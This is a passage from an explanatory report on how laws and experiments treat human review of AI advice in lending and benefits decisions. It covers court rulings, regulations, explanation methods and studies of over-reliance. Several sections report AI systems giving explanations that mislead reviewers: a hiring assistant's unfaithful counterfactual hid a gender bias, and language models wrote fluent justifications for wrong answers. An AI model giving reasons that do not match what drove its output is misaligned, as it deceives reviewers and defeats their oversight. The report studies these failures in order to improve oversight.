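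The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. The Court of Justice was concerned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain the score and the lender would not be able to.

As Laux and Ruschemeier read the judgment, a decision counts as automated under the GDPR when the automated result was decisive, even if an employee had real power to decide otherwise. A bank can therefore comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still make automated decisions under the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that SCHUFA's scoring system meets the AI Act's definition of AI, so some credit scores may come under the GDPR alone.

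The court did not specify how often a lender must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it. Records of how often reviewers follow the model could become evidence. In the earlier example of 200 loan cases, reviewers with Design A gave up their own view in 60 of the 70 cases where they first disagreed with the model. A court might well conclude from this that the model was making the decisions.

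### What a meaningful explanation must contain

When an organisation makes an automated decision of this kind, Article 15 of the GDPR entitles the person to meaningful information about the logic involved. The Court of Justice interpreted this requirement in February 2025 in Dun and Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), a case in which a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment.

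The Court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to produce the result. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a mathematical formula nor a description of every step would be sufficient. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

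The explanation has to describe how the company actually used the person's data, so a post hoc explanation that misdescribes the model carries a legal risk. A company can't refuse to explain simply because its method is a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that these GDPR rules do not reach. The decision need not be solely automated, so the article covers cases where a loan officer considers the system's advice but makes the decision themselves. It applies only to high-risk systems, and only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Both limits may reduce its practical effect, according to a contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme. For a bank whose reviewers exercise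 independent judgement, however, Article 86 may be the main source of the applicant's right to an explanation.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must generally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Stating only that the applicant did not reach the required score or meet the lender's internal standards is not enough. According to the regulation's official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

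The commentary also covers lenders that combine a score with human judgement. If the score alone led to the refusal, the reasons must come from the scoring system. If the applicant passed the scoring stage and an employee then refused the loan, the reasons must come from the employee's assessment. If the score fell into a middle band and the employee refused after looking at the file, the reasons must come from both. In this last case, the bank needs a record of the employee's own reasons, because the letter should not just copy the model's two main factors.

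The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the regulation, applied these rules to AI in two circulars, issued in 2022 and 2023. In the first, it rejected the excuse that a model is too complex to explain. In the second, it warned lenders not to pick the nearest reason from the sample form if that reason does not accurately describe why they refused credit. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check the status of both circulars before citing them. The regulation itself requires lenders to give specific reasons, whether or not the circulars are still in effect.

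### What financial supervisors expect

Canada's federal banking and insurance supervisor published Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. The supervisor asks institutions to rate the risk of each model, including AI models, and to match their controls to the rating. They can consider factors such as the model's complexity, autonomy and effect on customers. A bank could reasonably require closer review for loan decisions than for marketing, but the guideline does not set how many wrong recommendations reviewers must catch.

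The Bank of England takes a similar approach to model risk. Its supervisory statement SS1/23 has applied since May 2024 to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. In a 2024 survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, firms reported that 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Human involvement is therefore normal in British finance, although these figures do not measure how well people catch errors.

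International bodies are less specific about individual decisions. In 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities, described limited explainability as a source of model risk and raised concerns that many firms might depend on the same few suppliers. In its 2021 guidance, IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, asks firms to make senior managers responsible for AI, to test and monitor their systems, and to employ staff with the skills to do so. Supervisors can then hold a named manager responsible for poor review, but reviewers still need a way to recognise when the AI's advice is wrong.

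### What the law leaves to designers

None of these texts sets a required level of calibrated trust or a maximum rate of over-reliance. Article 14 comes closest because it requires effective oversight, but it does not specify how to measure effectiveness. It also leaves the choice of explanation open, so a provider could use feature attributions, similar past cases or a model simple enough to need neither, provided that reviewers can interpret the output correctly. The Act does not require a confidence figure for each case or specify whether a loan officer should read the file before or after seeing the recommendation.

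The only detailed review procedure in Article 14 is for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, such as by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Nothing similar applies to loans or benefits. A second reviewer might not help if both reviewers saw the same wrong recommendation first.

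Laux and Ruschemeier want the future standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that the requirements can change as the evidence does. They suggest that testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias could be the gold standard, but doubt that legislators or standards bodies will demand it for every high-risk system because of the cost. A checklist that psychologists have verified would be cheaper.

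An organisation can set its own threshold in the meantime. Before introducing a loan model, a bank could decide what share of wrong recommendations its reviewers must reject in test files, and what share of correct ones they must follow. It could then test the reviewers under a normal workload and delay the launch if they fell short. The results would help to show that its oversight is effective, which training attendance records cannot do.

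## Do explanations help users tell correct advice from wrong advice?

Explanations often make people follow a system's advice more, whether the advice is right or wrong. They help people reject wrong advice mainly when people can check the explanation against other evidence, and few of the explanations tested in experiments have allowed this. For example, feature attribution, the type researchers have tested most, can correctly calculate how much each input contributed to the advice even when the advice is wrong.

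### How a feature attribution is computed

Suppose a model estimates an applicant's risk of default from two inputs, income and arrears (missed payments). With neither input, the estimate is 10%, the average for all applicants. It is 14% with income alone, 22% with arrears alone, and 30% with both. A feature attribution divides the 20-percentage-point difference between the applicant's estimate and the average between the two inputs.

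Each input's contribution depends on the order in which the inputs enter the calculation. Income adds 4 points if it comes first, but 8 if it comes after arrears. SHAP solves this problem with Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each input's contribution over every possible order.

| Order | Income adds | Arrears add |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 14 − 10 = 4 | 30 − 14 = 16 |
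| Arrears first | 30 − 22 = 8 | 22 − 10 = 12 |
| Average | 6 | 14 |

Income gets 6 points and arrears get 14, which add up to the 20-point difference between the average applicant and this one. The calculation grows quickly with more inputs. Eleven inputs have 2,048 possible combinations, so software often uses shortcuts or samples.

Most models cannot run with an empty field, so the software also needs a substitute for any input it leaves out. A common solution is to fill the field with values from other applicants and average the results. The 14 points for arrears are therefore measured against a particular group of applicants, and a different group would give different figures.

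The attribution accounts for the score but does not show that the score is right. Suppose the bank has recorded another customer's missed payments in this applicant's file, and his true risk is about 14%. The model still estimates 30% and attributes 14 points to arrears. The figures would add up just as well if the arrears were real but the model gave them too much weight. The loan officer could find the first error by checking the recorded arrears against the applicant's bank statements, but she could not find the second from the chart.

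### Faithful, understandable and useful

An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents what the model computes. It is understandable if the reviewer can interpret it correctly, and useful for detecting errors if it helps her reject more wrong advice without rejecting more right advice. An explanation can have some of these properties without the others. The attribution above is faithful and fairly easy to read, but the loan officer cannot tell from it that the model overweights arrears.

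Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, doubt that a post hoc explanation of a complex model can be completely faithful. They argue that if a simpler model matched the original in every respect, people could read the simpler one instead, and the original would no longer be opaque. So either the explanation differs from the model in some way, or nobody knows whether it does.

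Part of this problem is that the explanation is incomplete. Income adds 4 points on its own and arrears add 12, but together they add 20. The Shapley method splits the extra 4 points equally, which gives exact values of 6 for income and 14 for arrears. These values don't show that income adds 8 points, twice as much, once the arrears are included. A loan officer who took 6 points to be the effect of income on its own would be mistaken, even though the software had calculated everything correctly.

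### Early experiments

Many early studies reported that explanations improved people's decisions. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that these improvements appeared only where the AI alone was more accurate than both the people and the best human-AI team. Under those conditions, anything that makes people follow the AI more often will raise their accuracy.

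Bansal and colleagues tested, on three datasets, an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. The people and the AI did better together than either did alone, but explanations did not increase the gain. The explanations made participants more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct.

People may over-rely on AI because of automation bias, or because they judge that checking its explanation isn't worth the effort. Vasconcelos (2022) argues for the second reason in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In five studies with 731 participants, people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. How much they over-relied on it depended on the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money they could earn. Explanations reduced over-reliance in some conditions.

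This result is encouraging, but a maze is unusually easy to check, because a person can trace the suggested route and see whether it reaches the exit. A loan officer cannot check a repayment prediction this way, because the applicant's next five years of repayments have not happened yet.

### What the meta-analyses found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. It reports differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07). The loss was slightly larger in tasks where people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27), as when a loan officer grants or refuses a loan.

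Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either result. This makes a large, general benefit unlikely, but it does not prove that explanations have no effect, because the comparison is between experiments that also differed in their tasks, participants and systems.

Whether the people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues give an example from experiments that used the same interface for two tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate in each. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to follow it every time. In identifying birds, they were 81% accurate alone and 90% with the AI. A likely reason is that people who know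 a subject well also know better when to overrule the advice.

The same researchers have since repeated their analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to do most of the work of finding and reading the papers. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, in the 171 results that allowed this comparison (g = −0.35).

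This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). People can also improve on their own performance by simply following a good system more often, so this result does not necessarily reverse the earlier one. *AutoAnalysis* does not report a similar link for gains over the person or the system alone, whichever was better, which would be stronger evidence that explanations help people choose when to follow the advice. The analysis was also exploratory, and the paper warns that it cannot establish cause and effect.

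### Four types of explanation in loan decisions

*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reports an experiment closer to the work of a bank. In it, 288 people recruited online decided whether to accept or reject loan applications. One group had no AI. A second saw the model's recommendation, its confidence and its overall accuracy. The other four groups also saw one type of explanation each: three similar past applications, a SHAP chart, a rule, or three counterfactuals.

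Each participant practised on eight applications, seeing the right answer after each, and then decided eight more without feedback. The model was wrong on three of the second eight, although participants had read that it was 83% accurate. The right answer was the accept-or-reject label in a public dataset, so the experiment did not test whether people could predict repayment.

In Cau and Spano's study, feature attributions raised the estimated odds of a correct decision by about 40% over the baseline (p = 0.035), and counterfactuals raised them by about 48% (p = 0.015). Neither result met the study's significance threshold of p < 0.01, which Cau and Spano had set because they were testing several hypotheses. They nevertheless report in the abstract that counterfactuals improved overall accuracy, which is more than this test supports.

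A follow-up analysis found that, with counterfactuals, participants' reliance depended more on whether the advice was right (p = 0.005), as would happen if they were better at detecting errors. However, Cau and Spano examined many such combinations after the main tests, and only three of the eight recommendations were wrong, so another experiment would have to confirm the result.

Participants also found counterfactuals harder to understand than the SHAP charts. A bank that asked its staff which was clearer would probably choose the charts, even though they were no better at improving decisions. Some participants did see the limits of the charts, and ten wanted to know why the model had given each attribute its weight.

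Participants were poor at recognising wrong advice, whatever they were shown. They followed the three wrong recommendations 72%, 73% and 85% of the time, an average of 77%, but followed the five right ones only 69% of the time on average. This was partly because the model happened to show high confidence in two of its three errors. The participants also had little experience of lending, so loan officers might do better.

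### A plausible explanation that hid the real reason

An explanation can also hide a bias that the reviewer needs to know about. In *When Bias Backfires*, Kuhl and Bush (2025) asked people to act as hiring managers and make 60 choices, each between two candidates. Participants made the first 20 choices alone, the next 20 with an AI assistant and the last 20 alone again. When the candidates were a man and a woman, the assistant always recommended the man to some participants and always recommended the woman to others.

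Half of the participants also saw a counterfactual such as "If candidate B's Education had been higher, I would have recommended candidate B." This explanation was unfaithful, because the assistant chose by gender and a higher score would not have changed its recommendation. A participant could not have detected this by checking the education score, which was in fact lower.

Kuhl and Bush analysed 294 participants after exclusions for data quality, and only eight of them mentioned any systematic bias. When the candidates had comparable qualifications, participants followed the assistant about 70% of the time. The counterfactuals had no significant effect on how often they did so (p = 0.12) or on how much they trusted the assistant (p = 0.38).

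The explanations did affect what people did afterwards. Participants who had seen only recommendations shifted towards the gender that the assistant had favoured, while those who had also seen counterfactuals shifted the other way (p = 0.003 for the difference in pattern). This comparison includes only 130 participants because it required pairs of candidates with equal total scores. Preferring women after the assistant favoured men is still a bias, so the reversal doesn't show better judgement.

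A reviewer who sees one case at a time is unlikely to discover a rule like this. An organisation can find it much more easily by comparing recommendations across many cases, for example by giving the system pairs of files that differ only in gender.

### Feedback on past decisions

Most experiments give people no chance to learn when the AI is wrong. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases without practice.

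When people had explanations but no feedback, they did worse with the AI than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (g = 0.30), but its 95% interval (−0.18 to 0.48) included zero. Without explanations, feedback seemed to make little difference. Berger and colleagues suggest that feedback lets people learn which explanations go with reliable advice. For instance, a loan officer might learn that recommendations based mainly on a short credit history are often wrong.

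The evidence for this is weak. Only 24 of the results came from conditions with both explanations and feedback, and no experiment in the set varied the feedback, so the studies that gave it may have differed from the others in other ways. In the loan experiment by Cau and Spano, eight practice cases with feedback did not stop participants from following wrong advice.

Feedback is also scarce in lending, where lenders learn the right answer late or never. A bank could instead train staff on closed files for which it has established the correct answer, showing them the model's explanation and the answer together.

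### Separate assessments that agree

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested whether people notice errors in an AI's recommendation if they can see the separate assessments behind it. In the study, 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced. An AI assessed each car from its photographs, from its specifications and from both together. Some participants saw only the combined assessment, and others saw all three. The researchers also varied whether participants saw a written explanation.

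The researchers chose the cars so that the combined advice was right 75% of the time, whether or not the photographs and specifications led to the same assessment. Agreement between the two was therefore no evidence that the advice was right.

| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Combined advice only | 69.8% | 41.9% |
| Separate assessments as well | 74.7% | 35.8% |
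| No explanation | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| Explanation | 74.6% | 37.7% |

Showing participants the separate assessments made them follow right advice more often and reject wrong advice less often. When the two assessments of a car agreed, showing them raised the rate at which participants followed right advice from 70.8% to 80.0%, but lowered the rate at which they rejected wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the assessments conflicted, showing them changed almost nothing.

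Explanations also helped people accept right advice, but not reject wrong advice, where the small fall could be due to chance.

Both assessments came from the same model, so they could share the same errors. A bank could easily create a similar problem by showing two scores, one based on the application form and one on a credit report, that both use the same outdated debt figure. The scores would probably agree, and a loan officer could mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

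### Can explanations calibrate trust at all?

Afroogh and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop trying to explain opaque models to users after the fact. They would rather have qualified experts test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. They criticize explanations meant to build or calibrate users' trust, but accept that the same explanation tools can help developers find faults.

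The experiments support much of this criticism, but not the stronger claim that explanations cannot calibrate trust. Explanations reduced over-reliance in some of the maze conditions. Kuhl and Bush also cite a clinical study by Lee and Chew in which counterfactuals reduced over-reliance by 21% compared with feature attributions. The type of explanation can therefore matter, but this comparison doesn't show whether giving no explanation would have been even better. In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, highlighted words reduced under-reliance by helping people switch to correct advice.

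An explanation can help users catch errors even if it isn't perfectly faithful to the model. For example, a chart might exaggerate the effect of an applicant's debt but still lead the loan officer to check the debt figure and find that it is out of date.

Expert testing doesn't replace this kind of check, because the loan officer can't tell from a model's accuracy across many cases whether the recommendation in front of her is wrong.

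### Can the reviewer check the answer?

The mixed results make more sense if explanations help mainly by letting people check the advice. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that an explanation is useful only as far as it lets a person verify that the AI's answer is correct, whether or not it describes how the AI reached that answer. By this standard, a route through a maze is an excellent explanation, while a list of weights is usually a poor one. The paper adds that most tasks do not allow easy verification whatever the explanation, so even a better method would have limited benefits.

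This argument fits most of the evidence here. Participants in the loan experiment could compare the SHAP chart only with the application. The hiring managers could check the education score but not the rule behind the recommendation. The used-car buyers saw more of the AI's assessments but no new evidence about the car.

Looking closely at the model's reasoning may distract people from the case. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people who saw how a model reached its prediction were less likely to notice large errors.

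Regulated decisions differ in how much a reviewer can verify. If a system recommends refusing a benefit because the claimant's savings exceed the legal limit, the official can check the recommendation by comparing a bank statement with the limit. A loan officer can verify the facts behind a risk score but not the risk itself. A fraud investigator can confirm that two claims share an address, but still has to find out whether the claimants are a couple, flatmates or the same person.

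Even when users can check the data behind a recommendation, the check has to be quick enough that they will do it. Suppose a loan officer has forty files, and eight have wrong recommendations, two of them because of incorrect or outdated data. If she needs six minutes to find the document behind the main reason, checking every file takes four hours, and she probably won't do it. If the screen shows the debt figure with its date and source beside the applicant's own documents, she might need one minute per file and could find the two data errors in forty minutes.

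The other six wrong recommendations would remain, because in those cases the data are correct but the model's assessment of the applicant is wrong. To catch them, the officer needs information the model doesn't have, such as that a local employer has just offered the applicant a permanent job.

Users may spend extra time on an explanation without checking it. In *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), 47 trained tutors and 48 other people judged whether tutors had praised students effectively. A language model suggested an answer and, in some conditions, highlighted the words that supported it. Highlighting raised the average time per case from about 6 seconds to about 12, but had no significant effect on accuracy or over-reliance. A bank with the same results would use twice as much staff time on each decision without making better ones.

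The trained tutors were no more accurate overall than the untrained participants: they decided 71% of cases correctly, compared with 75%. They accepted fewer of the wrong suggestions but also rejected more of the right ones. An agency should therefore test its own experienced staff rather than assume that they will use an explanation well.

### When an interpretable model is preferable

An organisation can avoid the question of faithfulness by using an inherently interpretable model, because the model's own steps are the explanation. A simple credit scorecard might start every applicant at 50 points, subtract 20 for recent arrears and add 10 for a stable income. The loan officer can repeat the calculation by hand. If she finds the arrears belong to someone else, she knows the score should be 20 points higher, whereas with a complex model she would have to run it again.

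An interpretable model is preferable when it is about as accurate as the complex one on the organisation's own cases. The comparison should cover final decisions after human review, because a slightly less accurate model can lead to better decisions if reviewers catch its errors more easily. Suppose a complex model gets 820 of 1,000 applications right and a scorecard gets 810. With the complex model, reviewers correct 12 errors but overrule 10 correct recommendations, which leaves 822 correct decisions. With the scorecard, they correct 30 errors and overrule 15 correct recommendations, which leaves 825. These figures are invented, and the result could go the other way, so the organisation would have to run the test.

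The inputs also have to be meaningful to the reviewer and few enough to follow. A linear model with 200 inputs is transparent in principle, but a reviewer with forty files to decide will not read it all. An input such as "behavioural index 7" is little help to a loan officer, who cannot compare it with any document.

The case for an interpretable model is strongest when the organisation must give the affected person exact reasons. A lender that has to state why it refused credit can take the reasons directly from a scorecard, whereas a post hoc method might misdescribe the model. The case is also strong when a legal rule largely determines the result. If entitlement depends on income, savings and household size, an agency can program the rule directly and has little reason to train a complex model to imitate past decisions.

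An interpretable model guarantees only that the explanation is faithful to how the model reached its result. A scorecard can give arrears too much weight, just as a complex model can, and a tired reviewer can accept its result without checking it. If the complex model is much more accurate, or has to read letters and scanned documents a scorecard cannot handle, the organisation will usually do better to keep it. The organisation should then show reviewers the passages and figures they need to check the advice.

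## What changes when a language model writes the explanation?

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, produces text in response to text. It can turn a chart of weights into a readable paragraph and answer a reviewer's questions about it. People who read such text tend to feel they understand more, but the experiments that also measured their decisions did not find them any better at rejecting wrong advice. Links to sources helped, although most people never opened them.

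### Where an unfaithful statement can enter

In the simplest arrangement, one model produces the advice, an explanation method such as SHAP produces a chart of figures, and a language model puts those figures into words. Take the earlier applicant whose missed payments added 14 points to his estimated risk of default. A language model might write that missed payments raised the estimate by 14 points and that the applicant has trouble managing money. The 14 points come from the chart, but the remark about managing money comes from neither the chart nor his file. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) distinguishes this risk, that the text may misrepresent the chart, from the risk that the chart may misrepresent the model.

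A reviewer may also be able to ask questions about the advice. The language model answers by choosing an explanation method and describing the result, but it can choose the wrong method. Suppose the loan officer asks whether the recommendation would change if the applicant's largest debt were gone. The software has to rerun the loan model without that debt to find out. The language model might instead quote the average effect of debt across all applicants, or write a plausible answer without running anything, and the officer could not tell from the screen whether the loan model had been rerun.

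Sometimes the language model gives both the recommendation and the reasons for it. For example, a benefits office might use one to read a claim with its attachments and recommend a decision. In that case there is no separate calculation to check the reasons against, and they can be persuasive without describing what led to the recommendation.

A language model can easily write a readable explanation for a wrong answer. While preparing an experiment for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT to explain why the right answer to each of 12 factual questions was correct, and also why a wrong answer was correct. It produced a readable explanation every time, and only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves.

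### Easier to read, but better understood?

Generated explanations could help because most people learn little from a chart. Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, give the example of a system that recommends a change in medication and shows scores of +0.12 for age and +0.15 for kidney function. But a nurse needs to know why the change makes sense for this patient. Meske and colleagues draw on interviews with six nursing staff in German home care and six AI experts to argue that language models can adapt an explanation to the reader's training and language, answer follow-up questions and relate the advice to professional practice. These abilities could also be useful in a benefits office with both new and experienced staff.

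Truss and colleagues tested whether generated text makes charts seem clearer. They showed 128 people recruited online seven charts, including one that showed which inputs mattered most to a credit-risk model. Each participant saw every chart once alone and once beside text that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, had written from the chart and background information. With the text, agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. People who rarely used explanation tools gained the most. An earlier test with 63 people and an older model gave similar results.

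These are ratings, and nobody checked whether the participants had understood the charts. The language model was also instructed to mention any accuracy improvements from the original studies, which may have raised the ratings. Its text about a chart of a faulty circuit board, for example, ended with the statement that such charts had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That could easily make readers trust the prediction more without helping them judge the board in front of them. The same chart had the largest gain in perceived understanding.

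Nearly all of the gain in trust was associated with the gain in perceived understanding. Truss and colleagues accept that people may have understood the charts better, or that logical-sounding text may only have made them think they did. For high-stakes uses, they recommend also testing comprehension, error detection and reliance.

### A conversational assistant for loan decisions

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) measured reliance in an experiment on loan applications. 306 people decided ten applications, first alone and then with a model's recommendation. One group saw only the recommendation. Another also had a dashboard with five explanation tools, including a SHAP chart, a counterfactual and a way to change the application and rerun the model. Two groups used the same tools through an assistant with fixed questions, and for one of them the assistant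 also referred to the reasons participants had given for their first judgement. The last group could type any question to an assistant based on GPT-4, which chose among the tools and described the results.

| Group | Right final decisions | Switched to right advice | Kept their own right judgement | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 62% | 35% | 57% | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% | 34 minutes |
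| Assistant with fixed questions | 67% | 60% | 23% | 52 minutes |
| Fixed questions that referred to the participant's reasons | 64% | 52% | 26% | 45 minutes |
| Language-model assistant | 63% | 48% | 11% | 62 minutes |

The loan model alone was right 70% of the time, so every group would have done better by always following its advice. The differences in accuracy between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.059), but the differences in self-reliance are much larger. When participants were right and the model was wrong, those with the language-model assistant kept their own judgement only 11% of the time, compared with 57% for those with no explanation. The group with the assistant also spent almost three times as long.

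This does not prove that the language model itself caused the harm. The language-model group did significantly worse on self-reliance than the dashboard group, but He and colleagues report no significant difference between it and the groups with fixed questions. Each participant also saw only about three wrong recommendations. The researchers added the language-model group later, outside their registered plan.

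He and colleagues also compared the SHAP ranking with the three inputs that each participant named as most important to their decision. The match was significantly worse with the language-model assistant than with any of the other explanation tools. This comparison tests understanding only indirectly, because a person may know what the model relied on and still weigh the case differently. Participants in all four groups that had explanations rated them about equally complete, clear and useful, so a bank that chose an assistant based on staff ratings would not have noticed the problem.

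He and colleagues suggest the illusion of explanatory depth as a possible cause, in which people believe they understand something in more detail than they do. Their experiment did not test this directly, but the explanation fits the results, and a fluent assistant that always has an answer could well encourage the illusion.

### Sources and visible contradictions

Kim and colleagues tested what happens when the language model gives the answer itself. They asked 308 people to answer eight two-choice questions with help from "Theta", a fictional assistant whose answers the researchers had prepared. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

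| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed with wrong answers so often partly because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, and a reviewer's screen should do the same.

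Whether to add an explanation to the sources depends on how often the assistant is right and which errors matter more. Suppose an assistant had the same effect on its users and gave 1,000 answers, 800 of them right. With sources alone, people would accept 587 right answers and 136 wrong ones. Adding an explanation would raise those numbers to 639 and 154. People would make more correct decisions overall, but only because they would follow the assistant more often. An agency that uses such an assistant to stop benefits might reasonably prefer the sources alone.

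Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly only 37% of the time, even though the links were real and relevant. The rate was 24% for people who had sources but did not open them. More careful people may open more links, so the sources may not account for the whole difference.

Participants also agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contained a contradiction (69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when it did not). One such explanation put more than two thirds of South Americans in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make the share roughly half. The result is based on only three questions. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so Kim and colleagues could not test whether contradictions would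 also make people reject right answers.

Files in a benefits office often contain contradictory evidence. For example, a claimant's payslip may show £1,450 a month and the tax record £1,720. If a language model summarises the file and mentions only one figure, the official loses a sign that something needs checking.

### Evidence on the same screen

People read far more of the evidence when it is easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 208 people judged whether to use a language model's verdict on each of eight factual claims or do more research. Half the verdicts were wrong. Participants could open the two documents behind each verdict on the same page, and 64% opened both for every claim. Some also saw a generated explanation of either the verdict or the model's uncertainty about it.

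The explanations did not measurably change reliance. Across all groups, participants used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. Those who had explanations of the verdict rated them more useful than a plain restatement, but they also read less. Among people without a real explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 57% of those who saw explanations of the verdict and 55% of those who saw explanations of uncertainty.

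Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence helped participants judge the verdicts. This is plausible, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment could not measure how much difference it made. The researchers had also edited the explanations so that they referred to the documents properly. Rejecting a verdict was easy because participants could ask for more research without deciding whether the claim was true, which a loan officer with forty files cannot do every time.

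The researchers had removed the names of the documents' sources, and some participants judged the documents by their appearance. Several took the presence of statistics as a sign of credibility. A reviewer should therefore see each document's source and issue date.

### What makes a generated reason convincing

People experienced in a subject also respond to how an explanation looks. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (May 2026), Gor, Sung and colleagues observed 23 experienced trivia players in 24 competitive matches with 16 AI systems. On some questions, a team first agreed on an answer, then saw two AI answers with reasons and confidence scores, and then gave its final answer. Over 1,440 such decisions, the teams were right 42.8% of the time before they saw the AI answers and 81.7% of the time after.

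The researchers measured 57 features of the AI systems' explanations and asked which predicted that the answer was right and which predicted that the team would choose it. The best predictors of a right answer included coherent reasoning and a good understanding of the question, both rated by a language model. Quotations and wording similar to the question influenced the teams more. Only grounding in evidence from the question was among the six best predictors of both a right answer and the team's choice. Teams gave up wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues.

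The study was observational, so better systems may simply have cited more evidence. The players could also check a quotation immediately because they had just heard the question. A loan officer can do this only if the quoted document is in front of her.

The players could also silence an AI system before it answered, on questions where any player could respond first. The researchers recorded 387 decisions about whether to let a system answer. A system's recent accuracy influenced these decisions most, and eight of the nine teams gained points by silencing their systems. Players could learn from a system's track record because they heard the correct answers during the match. Bank staff would need to get such a record from test cases or audits.

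Agreement between systems could mislead the teams. When one AI system repeated a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team failed to switch 64.5% of the time. A second language model that comments on the first could likewise keep a reviewer from changing a wrong decision.

### Do the stated reasons match what drove the answer?

Many users assume that a language model's explanations describe its actual reasoning. In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT. Nine of them thought its responses included a more or less faithful account of how it had reached the answer, often because the text proceeded step by step or cited sources. Three participants who knew language models well strongly disagreed.

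Research supports the sceptics. Kim and colleagues cite several studies in which language models' explanations often did not match the process behind the answer, and others in which people could easily manipulate the explanations, for instance to justify false information. They add that even developers find an explanation's faithfulness extremely hard to assess, particularly without access to the model's internals. The 2026 experiments by Warren, Truss and Gor measured how people responded to generated reasons but did not test whether those reasons had driven the output.

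An organisation can still partly test an explanation. If a system gives a short credit history as its main reason for recommending refusal, the bank can lengthen the history in a copy of the file and run the system again. It should run both versions several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. If the recommendation never changes, the credit history was probably not decisive, although a second problem may have been enough for refusal on its own. A change would show that the credit history matters in this case, but not that the system reasoned as the explanation describes.

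Meske and colleagues would sometimes prefer a plausible account in the user's own terms to full detail about the algorithm, though they also ask how designers can keep such accounts faithful. This may be sensible in training or patient education, but a plausible reason for a wrong recommendation makes it harder for a reviewer to catch the error. Giving such an account to a person affected by an automated decision may also be unlawful, because the GDPR entitles them to know how the company actually used their data.

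### Conditions for using generated text

An organisation that wants generated explanations should link each factual claim to a record in the case file. If the text mentions a missed payment in March, the link should open the bank statement at that entry, preferably on the same screen. Someone also has to test whether the records support the claims, since Kim and colleagues cite research in which AI search tools often made statements that their sources did not support. A correct link confirms that the payment was missed, but it doesn't show how much weight the model gave to the missed payment.

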